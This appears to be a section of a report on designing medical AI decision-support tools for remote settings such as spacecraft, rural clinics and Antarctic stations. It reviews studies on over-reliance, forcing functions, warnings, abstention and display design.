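Under time pressure, the first screen should contain only the immediate action, the check and the main alternative. Everything else can sit behind a button. The evidence that pressure worsens over-reliance is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, found that wrong AI advice led participants to abandon a correct assessment at a rate of 7%. Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent, but it seemed to make their effect on performance more severe.

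Designers have tried to reduce over-reliance with cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt quick acceptance of a tool's advice. For example, the tool may hide its advice until the user has entered an answer. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several such functions in 2021 and found that they reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most, and participants tended to dislike the functions that worked best.

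Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, measured the drawbacks of answering before seeing the AI's recommendation. In their first experiment, 159 online participants used a list of rules to choose medicines for sick aliens. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one, worth half a point, 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time. Participants worked both with and without a timer on the screen.

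| When the advice appeared | Timer | Average score | Seconds per puzzle | Wrong or second-best advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the puzzle | No | 74% | 48 | 51% |
| After the user's own answer | No | 75% | 65 | 37% |
| With the puzzle | Yes | 72% | 39 | 56% |
| After the user's own answer | Yes | 75% | 56 | 42% |

Answering first took about 17 seconds longer than seeing the advice immediately, with or without the timer. That difference was statistically significant, but the difference in over-reliance was not. In a second experiment with 316 people, among those who had a timer, people who saw the advice immediately were faster and over-relied more than people who answered first. Without a timer, the two designs did not differ significantly. Answering first did not make people clearly more accurate than seeing the advice immediately in either experiment.

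Later tests of forcing steps have been less encouraging than the 2021 result. In the diabetes study by Chen and colleagues, neither questions from the AI nor a step asking for the participant's own input significantly improved decisions, although only 18 people used each design. *AI Watchdog* cites a study with 373 participants in which three forcing steps failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into psychiatric judgements of violence risk, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking.

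Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, asked 214 online participants to review an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks, some with planted errors. One group had to identify the assumptions behind each plan, another had to consider what would happen if a step changed, a third did both and a fourth did neither. People who examined assumptions over-relied on the AI less than those who considered changes, but neither group differed significantly from the fourth group, so the study does not establish that examining assumptions reduces over-reliance. After adjustment for differences between tasks and participants, those who examined assumptions were less likely than the fourth group to judge the AI's work accurately.

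A forcing step is therefore worth testing but is not a proven safeguard. It makes most sense when the user has a reasonable chance of being right alone and the patient can wait. Entering a treatment plan takes longer than choosing a medicine for an alien, and even 17 seconds is too long when an airway is blocked. For emergencies, users could practise answering first during training and skip the step with a real patient. Swaroop and colleagues also note that experts may pay less attention to advice after working out their own answer, which is a drawback when the advice is right.

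If the user enters a plan first, the software should withhold it from the model until the model has produced its own answer. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) found that a clinician's views can push an AI in either direction, so a tool that has already received the officer's diagnosis gives a weaker second opinion.

### Novices, experts and occasional users

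Experts usually need less explanation than novices. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed 14 doctors and nurses from Australian intensive care units. They concluded that junior staff benefit more from explanations and that people need them less as they become familiar with a tool. Half of the participants asked for short, optional explanations. These were opinions about a prototype, and intensive care staff have colleagues close by. In the pathology experiment, more experienced participants depended less on the AI, but that correlation does not show which display would suit them.

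Novices need fuller guidance but can check less of it. A cardiologist may spot the mistake in an argument about a heart tracing that a novice might find convincing. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) reports that written explanations led to severe over-reliance even among medical experts in a simulated clinical task, although such explanations could help when combined with images marking what had influenced the AI.

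The best way to resolve this conflict is probably to give novices more step-by-step instructions and less of the model's reasoning. "Count the breaths for one minute; if there are more than 50, go to step 3" (the figure is illustrative) gives more guidance than a diagnosis, and the user can carry out each part. The evidence behind a suspected pneumonia diagnosis can wait until after the emergency. This recommendation is an inference from the experiments on checking, and it needs testing with novices who receive some wrong steps.

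A remote team may also include both kinds of user. According to Mani and colleagues, NASA now expects a four-person crew on a long deep-space mission to include at least one physician and an assistant with paramedic-level training. The Canadian system would provide short lessons when someone needs them, which could help the assistant take over if the physician fell ill. But the assistant cannot learn from a lesson written by the same AI that the AI has chosen the wrong procedure.

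How often people use a tool also matters. A daily user learns the layout and may learn some of the tool's weaknesses. Someone who opens the stroke screen once in a career needs plain labels, no abbreviations and the same layout as in training. These points rest on argument and on interviews such as those in Australia.

People may also scrutinize advice less when they see it rarely. In the second alien experiment, participants without a timer who saw advice on only some puzzles over-relied on it more than those who saw it on every puzzle. The effect was not significant under time pressure. The finding is still a reason to be careful with tools that often withhold an answer, because users may trust the answers they do get too much.

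### When warnings become routine

A warning that appears often catches more of the rare dangers, but people may stop acting on it. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 patients have a dangerous condition. A sensitive rule flags all 10 and 99 others, while a stricter rule flags 8 of the 10 and 20 others. If users act on half of the frequent warnings and 80% of the infrequent ones, the sensitive rule protects an average of 5 patients and the stricter rule 6.4. These response rates are invented, but a team can measure its own before choosing a rule.

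In field use, clinicians in Kenya often did not follow appropriate red alerts, though some may have been unable to. The Australian clinicians also expected false alarms to reduce their trust in a tool. A tool should therefore interrupt the user only when the danger is serious, the user can act on the warning, and delay would make matters worse. It can list lesser concerns beside the patient's record.

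A very strict rule about when the software may interrupt is riskier for a lone user at an isolated post than for a hospital team. In a hospital, a nurse or pharmacist may catch a danger that the doctor's software left out, but a lone user has nobody else to catch it. The designers could keep a short list of dangers that always trigger an interruption, however rare they are, and apply the strict rule to everything else.

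### Unfamiliar patients and languages

When local patients differ from those in the training data, the tool should state where developers tested it, correct for the local base rate and withhold answers for kinds of patient it has not been tested on. The effect of base rates can be calculated, but there is little evidence about how tools perform in ordinary clinics. Alamoudi and colleagues cite a review of 22 studies of AI for sorting patients by urgency, 19 of which took place in hospitals or emergency departments. The other three concerned primary care but relied on written cases or interviews, so none of the 22 tested the software on real patients in general practice.

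A model can also be accurate on average but perform poorly for one group. Alamoudi and colleagues suggest reviewing the model when the gap in sensitivity between groups exceeds a set limit, such as 5%. Small clinics would need to pool their patient data to measure such gaps.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) compared clinicians working alone, with all of an AI's predictions, and with some potentially harmful predictions withheld. Withholding those predictions reduced the damage from automation bias overall but led clinicians to miss more conditions. Some of them may have taken the absence of a prediction as reassurance. A tool that withholds an answer should therefore display "not assessed" where the answer would have been.

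To suit local users' language and literacy, the tool needs wording they can explain back correctly and audio for those who cannot read easily. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026) argues on ethical grounds that patients in sub-Saharan Africa should also receive a plain account, in their own language, of what an AI found and why. Such an account is also useful in practice, because a family deciding whether to travel needs to understand the advice.

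The way a message is framed affects reliance, so translating it is not enough. In Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain's *Designing with Culture*, 61 community health workers in rural India compared chatbots that gave identical health content in four styles: neutral, referring to what others usually do, using a story, and appealing to authority. The workers liked the story best, but it encouraged them to accept advice uncritically. The appeal to authority led to better-calibrated trust, although they liked it least. Here too, users' preferences were a poor guide for designers. The result comes from one group of workers and may not hold in another culture.

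### Working offline and answering for the outcome

Where power or connections are unreliable, the main functions should run on the device and the essential protocol should also exist on paper. The health organisation Last Mile Health reports that many community health workers have little or no electricity or network coverage and may have only a shared or unreliable device. Prototypes of the Canadian system are being tested in remote Indigenous communities in northern Canada, partly to learn about power supply and temperature control.

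The device should also show which version of the tool produced an answer. A large model may answer when the link works and a small one when it doesn't, and their accuracy may differ. Cypko and colleagues recommend designing for gradual failure, so that losing one sensor or function does not disable the rest. For example, a tool that loses its image analysis could still display drug doses and a checklist.

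Reliance also depends on who is accountable for the outcome. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 US workers who used AI at work for *From Tool to Agent*. The six in healthcare made the final decision themselves. Those in finance had to explain loan decisions made by software, so they were accountable for choices they did not control. A lone health worker formally resembles the healthcare group, but if she cannot check the AI's advice and has no plan of her own, her position may be closer to that of the finance workers.

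The tool should record what it displayed, what the user observed and why the user followed or rejected the advice. The employer should also decide in advance not to blame a worker who follows the agreed default if the outcome is bad. Otherwise, workers may protect themselves by following doubtful advice or by referring every child. These changes rest on argument and on interviews with 16 workers, none of whom was in a remote post.

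### Three settings compared

The table applies the features to three invented cases. In the first column, the medical officer near Mars treats the crewmate who cannot speak. In the second, a health worker sees a coughing child whose family would need a day to travel to hospital and back. In the third, a medic at an Antarctic station examines a colleague with severe abdominal pain in winter, when no aircraft can land. The station's satellite link to a doctor sometimes fails.

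| | Crew on a delayed link | Health worker deciding on a referral | Antarctic station |
|---|---|---|---|
| First screen | Care that is safe for both a clot and a bleed; the blood sugar check; a question about head injury; the earliest time for a reply from Earth | Danger signs that mean "go now"; a timer for counting breaths; then "refer" or "treat here and see again tomorrow" | "Call the doctor", with the measurements to take first; if the link is down, care that the medic can safely start alone |
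| Explanation on request | The facts the tool received, the main alternative and what no test on board can settle | Her count beside the guideline's limit, the share of flagged children here who are ill, and a recorded message for the family | Findings for and against each diagnosis, and the drugs in stock |
| When the tool abstains | Its confidence in the drug is below 92.5% for the officer or 85% for a less trained crewmate, or a finding makes the drug unsafe | A measurement is missing, a photograph is blurred or the child is younger than those in the tests | A doctor can answer in time, or the case is unlike those in the tests |
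| What the user does then | Continues the safe care, repeats the examination and updates Earth | Sends the child if there is a danger sign; otherwise calls a supervisor and arranges to see the child the next day | Follows the doctor's advice or, without a link, the stored protocol, and repeats the examination at set times |

On the ship, the message to Earth matters even if the reply comes too late for the first decision, because physicians may be able to advise on what to do in the hours that follow. If the officer falls ill too, the crewmate who takes over sees the same first screen.

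Both options have drawbacks for the health worker, so the tool should not treat referral as a harmless way to avoid mistakes. In the earlier village example, only 16 of every 100 flagged children were ill. The journey may still be worthwhile if the illness is dangerous, but the family should know the figure before paying the fare. Children with danger signs bypass the AI, which protects them if the model is wrong and saves time if the battery is low.

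A health worker may also have a person to call. In Ethiopia, Last Mile Health and the health ministry run HEP Assist, a call centre where clinical supervisors use an AI tool and talk health workers through difficult cases in four regional languages. By March 2026, more than 650 workers had used it in over 6,700 consultations. Last Mile Health reports that 90% of consultations were resolved, meaning the worker got the guidance she asked for, but this doesn't show that the guidance was right. A supervisor can catch the tool's mistakes only by thinking independently instead of reading out its answer.

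Last Mile Health plans to give at least 1,800 workers direct access to the tool, without going through call agents. Workers will get advice faster but lose a possible check on it. In a survey the organisation cites of more than 200 community health workers in 12 countries, half had received little or no training in AI, and one in six did not feel confident about when to question or override it. Before removing that check, the programme could test whether workers catch errors planted in the tool's advice, and it could keep the call centre for decisions such as referral.

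At the Antarctic station, the tool should usually stay in the background because a doctor can often answer in time. The doctor should form an opinion from the medic's findings before seeing the tool's, so that the two opinions are at least partly independent. The Antarctic column has the weakest support of the three. Cypko and colleagues describe such stations as having delayed telemedicine and non-specialist medical staff, but give no data on how those staff use AI.

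### One display or many?

Cypko and colleagues want displays that adjust automatically to a user's expertise and workload. They argue that future crews will include people with little medical training, and that a person's state of mind can change during a mission. Some experimental evidence supports treating users differently. Swaroop and colleagues could predict from the first half of a session which participants would over-rely in the second half. An exploratory analysis suggested that making the over-reliers answer first could improve their accuracy but would slow them down.

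However, identifying those people required puzzles with known answers. A tool in a clinic rarely has data on which of its recommendations were wrong, so it cannot distinguish users who over-rely on it from users who agree with it for good reasons. Training sessions with deliberately planted errors could provide this information if the team repeated them often enough.

The case for a single display is that people need to know where to look. If the software moves the blood sugar result when it classifies the officer as stressed, the officer has to search for it when searching is hardest. The classification may also be wrong. A crewmate who takes over may see a different screen from the one the officer was describing, and a physician on Earth giving instructions may be picturing another.

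Adaptive displays are also much harder to test. A tool with three levels of expertise, three levels of workload and separate online and offline modes has 18 versions. If each version needed the roughly 90 pieces of planted wrong advice estimated earlier, testing them all would take about 1,620. Testers could concentrate on the most dangerous combinations, but then users might encounter a version nobody had tested. Switches between versions need testing too, because a user may miss a warning that disappears when the display simplifies.

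Using one display for everyone is also risky, because a screen with everything an expert might want will overwhelm a novice, and an impatient expert may skip the check if the screen is written for novices. The Australian clinicians asked for short explanations with more detail on request, which would partly address this. The order and position of the main items would stay the same, and users would choose how much detail to open.

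On present evidence, a fixed first screen with optional detail is the safer starting point for an emergency tool. The content can still change with facts the software can establish reliably, such as the language, the remaining tests, the state of the connection and who has logged in. A team that wants the layout to adapt as well should first show that users catch more wrong advice with it than with the fixed screen, including when one person takes over a case from another.
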